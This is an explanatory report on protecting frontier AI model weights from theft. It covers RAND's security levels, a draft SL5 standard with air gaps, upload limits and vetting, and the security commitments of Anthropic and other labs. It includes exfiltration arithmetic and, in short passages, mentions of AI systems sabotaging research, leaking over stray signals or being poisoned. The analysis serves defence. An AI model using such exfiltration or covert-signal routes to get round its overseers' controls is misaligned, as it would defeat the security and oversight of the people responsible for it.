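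The calculation depends heavily on the layers failing independently. If all eight layers run on the same operating system and the OC5 attacker has a 5 per cent chance of knowing a flaw that defeats every one of them, the total risk rises from 1.7 to 6.6 per cent. Adding more layers on that operating system could never bring the risk below 5 per cent. An administrator with authority over several layers creates the same problem. A company that counts its layers without checking what they share will therefore overestimate its security.

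### How often the attacker can try

RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose a company's defences limit each operation to a 2 per cent chance of stealing the weights. If a state made 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

No state is likely to aim every operation at one company. With 20 attempts the chance would be 33 per cent, and with five it would be about 10 per cent. Real attempts are also not independent. Repetition helps the attacker less than the formula suggests if the same barrier stops every attempt, and more if the attacker learns from each failure.

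How strong the protection must be depends heavily on the number of attempts. To keep the yearly risk of theft at 10 per cent, a company that expects five OC4 operations can allow each one about a 2 per cent chance of success. A company that expects 100 such operations can allow each one only about 0.1 per cent.

A threat statement should include how often an attacker can attack, which is a capability like their budget, but leave how often they will attack to a risk assessment. "We protect the weights against OC4 operations" doesn't specify a number of attacks. A more useful version would be "We protect the weights against up to 20 OC4 operations a year, with at most a 10 per cent chance that any of them succeeds." An engineer can work out from this that each operation must have at most about a 0.5 per cent chance of success.

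Nuclear plants need such a number less, because armed attackers are likely to be killed or arrested if they fail, whereas hackers can often try again the next day from another country.

The same problem arises with weaker attackers. RAND treats an attack that scores 1 as infeasible, but that score covers any chance of success up to 20 per cent. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success and ten gangs each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. An SL3 company that attracts many criminals may therefore need some of the measures that the rule reserves for SL4.

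### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more protection, some slightly less, and some a few different measures. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including OC5, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

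On either of these extreme views, a company that builds SL5 to stop an OC5 operation is wasting its money. If SL3 is enough against every attacker, SL4 and SL5 are more than a company needs. If nothing stops an OC5 operation, SL4 is still worth having against ordinary state operations, but SL5 would not work. SL5 makes sense only if OC5 operations are very strong but a company can still make them fail.

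Tests could settle part of this. SL4 already calls for outside testers with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. A large AI company could afford to give such testers $10 million, the budget of an OC4 operation, and ask them to attack an SL3 system, although they would lack a state's legal cover and access to communications networks. If they failed repeatedly, that would support the view that SL3 is sufficient. No company can imitate an OC5 operation, which would require hiring 1,000 people with secret skills for several years, so the argument about OC5 is likely to continue without public evidence.

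The disagreement especially weakens the case for the step from SL3 to SL4. Six of the eight attacks that first become feasible at OC4 involve people, physical access or stray signals, all areas where the experts' opinions varied widely. Five of the eight score only 2 for OC4. If the experts had rated those five one point lower, the rule would have moved the measures against them to SL5. The other three attacks, which are the planted candidate, the pressure on the company and the evasion of physical controls, score 3, so the case for dealing with them at SL4 is stronger. However, if its scores are wrong, RAND expects them to underestimate strong attackers.

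The most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would most harm a company's productivity, collaboration and culture. Experts disagreed about how much these measures would help and how much harm they would do. For example, some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

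RAND's detailed measures for SL3 set a different limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits what they can take out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Software that makes copying difficult therefore lets more people work with the weights without being able to steal them. But many popular tools for finding faults in a model or studying how it works need full access to the weights.

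The experts agreed more easily on which measures to include than on which ones matter most. SL3 includes decoy files that raise an alarm when opened, although many experts considered them ineffective. A company that follows the whole list may therefore accumulate wasteful measures, as Herley described, with little guidance on which ones it could safely leave out.

There was overwhelming agreement on two priorities. One was modern, well-run basic infrastructure, without which a security team cannot see or control what happens on its network. The other was confidential computing, which protects the weights inside an isolated part of the processor while the model runs. In mid-2024 it was not yet ready for full-scale use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

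### Which level a model needs

A company can use the levels to work out which measures it would need to stop a given attacker, and roughly which attacker its existing measures would stop. But RAND writes that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required", so a company cannot tell from them whether a particular model is worth defending against that attacker.

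According to RAND's summary, the choice of security level depends on what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether a thief could get similar abilities elsewhere. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one has published its weights. Anyone can already download that model, so the other company would do little for public safety by spending heavily to protect its own weights, although it might still have commercial reasons to do so. RAND notes that people disagree about how much protection, if any, different models need.

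This makes the framework less complete than a design basis threat, but it avoids mixing cost with threat, a practice GAO criticised at the NRC. A company that finds SL4 too expensive can openly accept the risk from OC4 without describing the attacker as weaker than it is.

RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, because an attacker will use whichever way in is still open. A hardware limit on outgoing data does not help if a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on an ordinary server. However, a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years may have to begin the slowest measures early. RAND estimated that those needed against the strongest states could take about five years. No company could reach SL5 in 2024, and others have since drafted a more detailed standard for it.

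### Applying the method to ideas

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published the same kind of framework for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It uses the same five attackers and five parallel levels, ISL1 to ISL5. The evidence came from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and from follow-up interviews and published sources.

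Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attacks, including 38 from the earlier framework and six they added that matter because a person can remember an idea or read it on a screen. The added attacks include learning secrets from former employees, drawing them out of current ones in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Limiting outgoing data offers little protection against any of these.

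Changing the asset also changes which attackers are dangerous. The experts considered several attacks on research insights feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including the use of exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks rely on the defender's mistakes, so they require little skill. A security level therefore depends on the asset as well as the attacker, and a company that has reached SL4 for its weights cannot assume that its research insights are equally safe.

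The main defence is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive work to those who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This seriously hampers AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. ISL4 also restricts foreign travel and requires staff to report certain relationships. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected insights and provides living quarters on site.

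Experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether some of the advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded facilities, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Supporters of the measures that would most disrupt research generally accepted that the drawbacks were serious, and critics generally accepted the need for strong security, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular company.

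The framework does not settle that dispute, because it only estimates what a company would need to protect a given insight against a given adversary. The company has to choose both, and it may choose differently for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

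There are other reasons to make that choice. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled staff to apply it. Protecting weights can also focus on a few servers, whereas protecting ideas restricts the daily life of everyone who knows them. A secret technique may also lose its value quickly. If a rival is likely to discover it independently within six months, a shielded building that takes years to complete would come too late to protect it.

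A stolen training method can be more useful to a thief than a stolen model, because it can improve every later model the thief builds. A company that depends on one long-lasting discovery, known to only a few people, might reasonably protect it at level 4. It would still need to protect its weights, because they can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat adequate protection for the weights as a precondition for protecting the insights.

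## What would protection against the most capable states require?

Security level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's levels, should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by a leading state. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned that aim into requirements for buildings, networks, chips and staff. They wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The standard is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) and concentrates on measures that need years of preparation.

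### The adversary and the laboratory

The draft assumes an adversary from RAND's OC5 class, an operation with about 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues want to prevent this adversary from stealing, altering or disabling a company's most capable models. They also want to protect the research and software that would help a rival build similar models. The data that goes into the models needs protection too, because an attacker could poison it, as do the models' answers, because an attacker could use them to train a copy.

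The main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors. At that stage, Thiergart and colleagues argue, a model's value comes increasingly from internal research rather than from serving customers. This assumption shapes the design as much as the adversary does, because a laboratory without outside users can disconnect its models from the Internet, while a company running a public chatbot can't.

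Many of the same defences would help against an AI system that acts against its developer, though the draft leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

### From the threat to the requirements

| What the adversary can do | Main requirement | Effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Break in through an Internet connection, using unknown software flaws | An air gap, meaning no outside connection, around the whole research network | Outside data waits in a separate area for screening |
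| Take over computers inside that network | Inner "weight enclaves" that run only tested and signed code | No interactive coding on machines with access to the weights |
| Defeat the software defences of an enclave | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave | Large transfers travel on encrypted drives |
| Control the computer that operates an AI chip | Chips that keep that computer out of their memory | Companies must negotiate features with chip makers years ahead |
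| Pick up stray signals from equipment | Shielded rooms and racks | No wireless devices, and almost no windows |
| Recruit or plant an employee | Five levels of vetting, and two people present at all times | Escorts for everyone below the top level |

The division between the enclaves and the wider network lets research continue. Suppose a model inside an enclave designs an experiment and writes the code for it. No human has reviewed that code, so it must not run beside the weights. The enclave sends it to a confined machine elsewhere on the air-gapped network, where it runs with limited privileges. If the code is malicious, it still has to get back into an enclave to reach the weights.

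The requirements for chips follow from the assumption that the attacker will eventually take over an ordinary computer. An AI chip normally works under the control of a host, a conventional computer that loads its data and programs. Under the draft, data reaches the chip encrypted. The chip blocks the host from the relevant memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. It also runs only signed code, even if the attacker has full control of the host.

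Existing chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the host's processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A company can't add the missing features after delivery, because the manufacturer has to design them into the chip.

The draft borrows its shielding requirements from the standards US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret information. The racks for the most sensitive systems must weaken stray signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, on top of the shielding in the walls.

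Vetting is a weaker defence because a private company can only use records it may lawfully see, and an intelligence service can prepare its candidate to pass. The draft requires a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, interviews with candidates and their referees for the two highest levels, and new checks every 13 to 18 months.

### How a bandwidth limit slows a thief

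Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed limiting uploads to prevent the theft of model weights, which are much larger than most stolen secrets. A frontier model may fill a terabyte. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used.

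The time a theft takes is therefore easy to calculate:

> Days needed = data the thief needs ÷ data that can leave per day

The table uses an illustrative one-terabyte model. The last column uses RAND's assumption that a thief may need only a tenth of the file.

| Daily limit | Whole file | A tenth of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 1 day |
| 1 gigabyte | 2.7 years | 100 days |
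| 100 megabytes | 27 years | 2.7 years |

These are minimum times because they assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. That would leave none for legitimate work, and someone would probably notice. A thief who took only a tenth of a one-gigabyte allowance would need 1,000 days to copy the smaller file. But the limit has to apply to the combined output of all the enclaves that hold the model. If five enclaves could each send out a gigabyte a day, the 100 days in the table would fall to 20.

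The first row is roughly what a large public service would need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI's models produce a terabyte of text a day, so a single limit high enough for all of it would delay a thief by about a day. An internal laboratory needs far less. If 10,000 AI agents each sent 100 kilobytes (about 17,000 words) out of the enclave a day, they would send one gigabyte a day in total.

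A laboratory can reduce this further by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only a plan for a less capable model to carry out. Compressing the text also helps, because text generally compresses better than weights. If compression shrank the agents' text to a tenth of its size, the laboratory could lower the limit from a gigabyte to 100 megabytes, and the theft would take 2.7 years instead of 100 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes going further by having the most capable models only answer questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

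Under an upload limit, better compression of the weights would shorten the theft in the same proportion. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) nonetheless lists strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences. Thiergart and colleagues have not set an upload limit for SL5. They want each company to choose one based on its model's size and its threat model, and to use other controls if the model is not much larger than the output the company has to send.

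Even with outbound data limited to an average of one gigabyte a day, a training technique that fits in a ten-kilobyte file could leave in under a second. Nor can a limit stop someone from walking out with a drive. According to a later review of Greenblatt's post, the main benefit of a limit is that it forces attackers to use physical means. Guards, locks and vetting therefore matter more, and the encrypted drives used for large transfers become targets themselves.

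### How the threat changes the building

The intelligence agencies' building standard covers walls, alarms, entrances, soundproofing and stray signals. The draft applies only part of it, and which part depends on the threat. A company that mainly fears theft of model weights and encryption keys needs different rules from one that also fears sabotage, AI systems acting on their own and the loss of research secrets.

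Thiergart and colleagues don't say which rules belong to each set. The entries below are inferences from what each measure does.

| Measure | Theft of weights and keys | Sabotage, AI misbehaviour and loss of secrets as well |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, alarms and double-door entrances | Central | Central |
| Shielding against stray signals | Needed mainly for keys, which are very short | Needed for research secrets too, and against an AI model that might use the signals to communicate |
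| Soundproof walls | Little use | Central, because staff can reveal a secret in conversation |
| Separate power and cooling, spare parts | Little use | Central |

The last row matters because a saboteur doesn't need to get near the weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a prediction that China would delay shipments of replacement parts to American data centres after an attack. Shielded walls would not help a laboratory replace an electrical transformer if the shipment was delayed.

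The risk of sabotage may also justify protection against a rival country that already has equally good models and would gain little by stealing one. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that a close race would make sabotage more attractive. Once AI systems do most of the research, a laboratory that loses a few weeks might never catch up. Nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to be decisive, but a company that accepts this argument needs a design that protects against sabotage as well as theft.

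*SL5 Control Catalog*, a prototype website, applies the same method to individual measures. Users start with a baseline version of SL5 and can add controls by selecting further assumptions, such as "AI as Insider Threat" or "Distrust Construction Firms". Two of the four options are still placeholders.

### What it would cost a laboratory to operate

The largest operational loss may be the ability to train one model across several sites. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and enclaves can't connect to each other directly. Training across sites requires them to keep exchanging updates. If each update were as large as a one-terabyte model, a single exchange would take 1,000 days at a limit of one gigabyte a day.

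*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers similar limits as a deliberate way to prevent training across separate groups of chips, and suggests that a delay of ten hours per exchange might be enough to discourage it. The delay in the SL5 example is 2,400 times longer. Couriers with encrypted drives could be much faster, perhaps making one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention couriers as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Without couriers, a company would have to fit its whole training run into one site or find a method that needs far less communication.

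Staff would also work differently. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that government clearances were too slow for AI companies, that strict division of information would reduce their productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft addresses the last objection by letting an office in, say, San Francisco join the air-gapped network through an encrypted link, provided the office has the same kind of secure rooms as the data centre.

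That concession depends on a long-distance link, and Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure one against this adversary. They require at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a fault in one product doesn't expose the traffic. But if the devices use the same algorithm, a weakness in it would affect both. This worry has grown since they wrote the draft. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from undisclosed discoveries by AI companies.

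Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. Privacy rules in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff. The company's own security chief would certify that a building meets the standard, whereas the NRC evaluates a nuclear plant's security plan itself, even though the AI company faces a harder problem.

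One requirement is that companies screen all outside data for material designed to corrupt their models, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. Specifying the threat can show the need for a defence that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Preparing now and activating later

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than adopt all of these measures immediately. Companies would start now on whatever takes years, such as suitable buildings, chips with the right features and a vetting programme. The measures that slow research most could wait until a model justifies them.

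Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 takes three years to build from nothing and that an inadequately protected model has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen each year. A company that starts only when it has a model worth protecting faces a 27 per cent chance of theft before the work is finished. If the company has prepared and needs only six months, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. However, the company has to spend money on those preparations before it knows whether it will use them.

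The IAEA's advice on designing new nuclear plants follows the same logic. The timing matters for AI because companies are building so much, and shielding is much easier to put into a wall before construction than afterwards. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, US operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, which are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers.

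The strategy has two weak points. The first is that six months is a long time if a state already has someone inside the company. The second is that the draft leaves each company to decide which capabilities require activating SL5. A company in a close race has a strong reason to wait, because the air gap and the end of multi-site training begin to slow it down once SL5 is activated.

A facility that has never operated at SL5 may also fail when a company first needs it. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the task force's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies. Regular practice in such a facility could show whether six months is realistic.

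The schedule may still be too slow. Amodei's estimate would put the arrival of AI systems that build their own successors between early 2027 and early 2028, before the task force's target. The project's own page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also says that SL5 will likely arrive after automated AI research on the default path.

### The case for a national effort

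Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Institute for Progress, 2025) that companies would not reach SL5 by themselves. Companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security can fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo therefore proposed a two- to three-year US government programme to develop the tools for SL5 without yet requiring anyone to use them. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) also treats the security of these companies as a national responsibility.

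Under Nevo's plan, the government would release some of its own technology for resisting tampering, fund research on secure chips and help to screen staff. Hackers from American intelligence agencies and the military would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins. This would provide some of the realistic testing that no private company can buy. The government would first build small pilot sites that run finished models, then full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own both and operate them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

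Whether SL5 is feasible depends on what the facility has to do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a company or government could today use proven technology to build an SL5 site for running finished models. Such a site would have few connections, fixed software and very limited physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A laboratory that automates AI research is much harder to protect, because it has to train new models and run new code constantly. RAND's conclusion therefore supports Nevo's pilot sites more than the main use case in the SL5 draft.

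AI developers are also starting from a low level of security. Faisal, citing a *Financial Times* report, wrote in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the underlying assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems.

The construction cost looks affordable for the industry as a whole. A programme costing $30 billion over three years would add about 3 per cent to data-centre investment of $300 billion a year. Losing multi-site training and working more slowly could cost a company far more, but nobody has published a good estimate of either. A company that activated SL5 alone would bear that cost while its competitors did not, which is the best argument for a common requirement.

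One argument against requiring SL5 for today's models is that many will be obsolete within a year or two, and a thief may be able to download something nearly as good. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) partly supports this argument, since it describes a threat that grows with the models' capabilities. But the warning about encryption suggests that some AI companies already hold discoveries a hostile state would badly want. Those discoveries are probably small enough to pass through any bandwidth limit, so protecting them would depend on the air gap, the vetting and the soundproof rooms.

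A pilot site would be useful even if most current models don't need one. Nevo suggests using it in an emergency, when a model's dangerous abilities are discovered only after training. The developer could move that model to the site, if it had enough capacity, and continue to run its other models as before.

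## Which attackers do AI companies say they defend against?

AI companies that name an attacker mostly name criminals. Anthropic protects the weights of its most capable models against most non-state attackers. It lists the attackers it does not promise to stop: state programmes that target it specifically, about ten other groups with similar means, and employees with access to the weights. Unlike a nuclear operator, Anthropic chose these limits itself and decides whether it has met them.

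### How Anthropic's safety levels work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the latest version of a voluntary policy first published in September 2023. Early versions defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and since October 2024 each ASL has been a package of safeguards. A model needs a stronger package if it crosses a "capability threshold", which describes something dangerous that a model can do. ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 is for models that could, for example, significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon.

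Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the decision to apply ASL-3 as preparation for models increasingly likely to cross the threshold. One part of ASL-3 makes it harder to misuse the model through Anthropic's own products, and the other makes it harder to steal the model's weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes the attackers that the second part is meant to stop. The RAND classes in the last column are approximate matches inferred from the descriptions.

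| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? | Nearest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies | Yes | OC2 or OC3 |
| Employees with no route to systems that process the weights | Yes | OC3 |
| Employees who have access to those systems or can request it | No | OC3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to develop new zero-day attacks | No | Between OC3 and OC4 |
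| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 or OC5 |

Anthropic's standard excludes employees it calls "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines by their access rather than their skill. The standard therefore doesn't cover theft by a bribed researcher who works with the weights every day, even if the theft takes little skill.

ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, but the two standards are meant to stop different attackers. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as gangs, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

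### Why Anthropic excluded more insiders

Until May 2025, the only insiders that ASL-3 explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to the policy's public version history (Anthropic, 2026).

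Anthropic gave two reasons, both based on the threat. The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen if someone found a general way around the safeguards than if someone stole the weights. It added that too few employees could steal the weights to affect the risk significantly. The other danger it considered, an AI system sabotaging the company's research, generally did not depend on theft.

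The first reason is sound if the thief keeps the weights private. But a thief could post them online for everyone, and Anthropic cannot recall them the way it can repair a weakness in its own product. The second reason depends on how trustworthy each employee is. If 100 employees could take the weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is nearly 10 per cent. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of this kind.

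Anthropic excludes insiders from its standard, but its controls would still hinder a dishonest researcher. They include a second employee's approval for access to the weights, hourly logins for the most powerful accounts and limits on how fast data can leave. The company does not promise that these controls would be enough.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It still uses "ASL-3" to describe its existing protections, but it stopped defining future levels as lists of controls, which it had found too rigid. It now describes what argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument must cover. It also separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table simplifies three of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current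 on 2 December. It omits the fourth, which concerns sabotage by AI systems.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 or improve on it | Protect against individuals and small teams, including opportunistic thieves |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | Protect against well-resourced groups, probably at about SL4 |
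| Automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress | Complete ambitious security research projects, and log and analyse all critical development work | Protect against teams backed by leading states, probably at about SL4, and against insiders up to the chief executive |

The last two columns differ most in the bottom row. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that a leading state could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, but its own plan is to research "unprecedented levels of security". A company could complete all of that research and still be unable to stop such a state.

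Anthropic explains the difference as a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses to build stronger defences while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may be no safer. An unofficial copy of the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community.

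The recommendations become firmer in two situations. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic commits to matching those protections or waiting. Neither commitment applies in a close race against competitors with weak security, which is when thieves have the most targets.

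The recommendation is also less demanding than it sounds, because SL4 is not meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and a model that can automate AI research is an obvious target for such an operation. Anthropic says the required level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. A government that joined such a regime would no longer count as a threat to other members' model weights, so a treaty could change a company's threat model even if that government's hacking ability stayed the same.

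How well a company guards a model's weights also depends on when the model crosses the threshold. For automated research, Anthropic's test is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or whether AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. In July 2026 it clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Measuring the overall pace fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it is a poor way to decide how well to guard the weights, because a model that does half of a laboratory's research is worth stealing even if the pace has not doubled.

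### The August 2026 report

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections still cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-day attacks. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of defending against these excluded attackers.

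The exclusions had therefore barely changed since February, although the models had. In between, Anthropic developed Mythos 5, which its tests before release showed to be a significant advance in hacking ability. The company expects protection to become harder for three reasons:

- It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others.
- AI models are improving faster than defences, so attackers with access to them can do more.
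- Stricter customer checks and other safeguards make it harder to misuse or copy a model through ordinary access, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

The second point could undermine the exclusions. Anthropic excludes non-state groups partly by what they can do, and in February it counted about ten that could develop new zero-day attacks with state-level means. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, warns that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Suppose 1,000 groups might try to steal the weights. If ten are too strong for ASL-3, the standard covers 99 per cent of them. If AI tools raise that number to 100, it covers 90 per cent. Anthropic could still truthfully say that it protects against "most" non-state attackers, but ten times as many groups would be too strong for its defences. A company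 that excludes attackers by capability therefore needs to count regularly how many have that capability.

Anthropic's written policy also has no separate threshold for hacking ability, so that ability does not trigger stronger protection for a model's weights. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called it odd to leave cyber risk out of the core threat models. The omission matters for weight security because an intelligence service would want to steal a model that finds unknown software flaws.

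In practice the company has acted without a threshold. It kept Mythos 5 on invitation-only access because of its hacking ability, and released the same weights to the public as Fable 5 with more safeguards. At the end of November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was holding back its newest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay is reassuring about the company's judgement, but outsiders cannot predict the next one from the policy. Delaying release also does not stop someone from stealing the model before then.

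### Who decides whether Anthropic has complied

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside management. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

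Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request one. It didn't for the August report, according to thezvi, who thought it should at least do so next time. Separately, an outside party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not how good the results were. The reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time without anyone testing whether a criminal gang can steal the weights.

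The public cannot check this either. The August report lists ten security controls, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without revealing which six. Publishing every weakness would help thieves, but the NRC has shown that inspectors can test a plant against a threat the public never sees in full. The nearest equivalent for ASL-3 would be a team that imitates a well-funded gang, attacks the real systems, and publishes whether it succeeded.

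### What other companies promised in 2025

Four of Anthropic's competitors published policies in 2025 that differ in how clearly they describe a thief. Companies revise these documents often, so this comparison covers only the 2025 versions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security once a model reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in improving AI itself, but it did not specify which class of attacker that security had to stop. OpenAI's leadership made the decisions, advised by an internal safety group.

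Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, used RAND's scale. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Each recommended level implies a type of attacker. SL2 does not cover insiders, so under this scheme a model that helps with biological weapons would need less protection from its developer's own staff than one that greatly accelerates AI research.

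Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, promised to protect the most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That standard depends on the defender's means and doesn't specify an attacker, so nobody could test whether Meta had met it. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 specified a motivated attacker who does not work for a state, but described that attacker's resources in much less detail than RAND does.

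OpenAI and Google DeepMind had an explicit trigger for hacking ability and Anthropic did not, but Anthropic was much more specific about which attackers it could not stop. All three companies mainly judged for themselves whether they had complied.

### The reviews reported in December 2026

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that the security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 also found both highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Faisal attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3. The difference matters because a company just below SL3 may be vulnerable to a well-organised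 gang.

Anthropic objected that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems, which is a serious limitation. An outsider may not know about a control that works well or a forgotten copy of the weights, so the true security level could be higher or lower than the rating.

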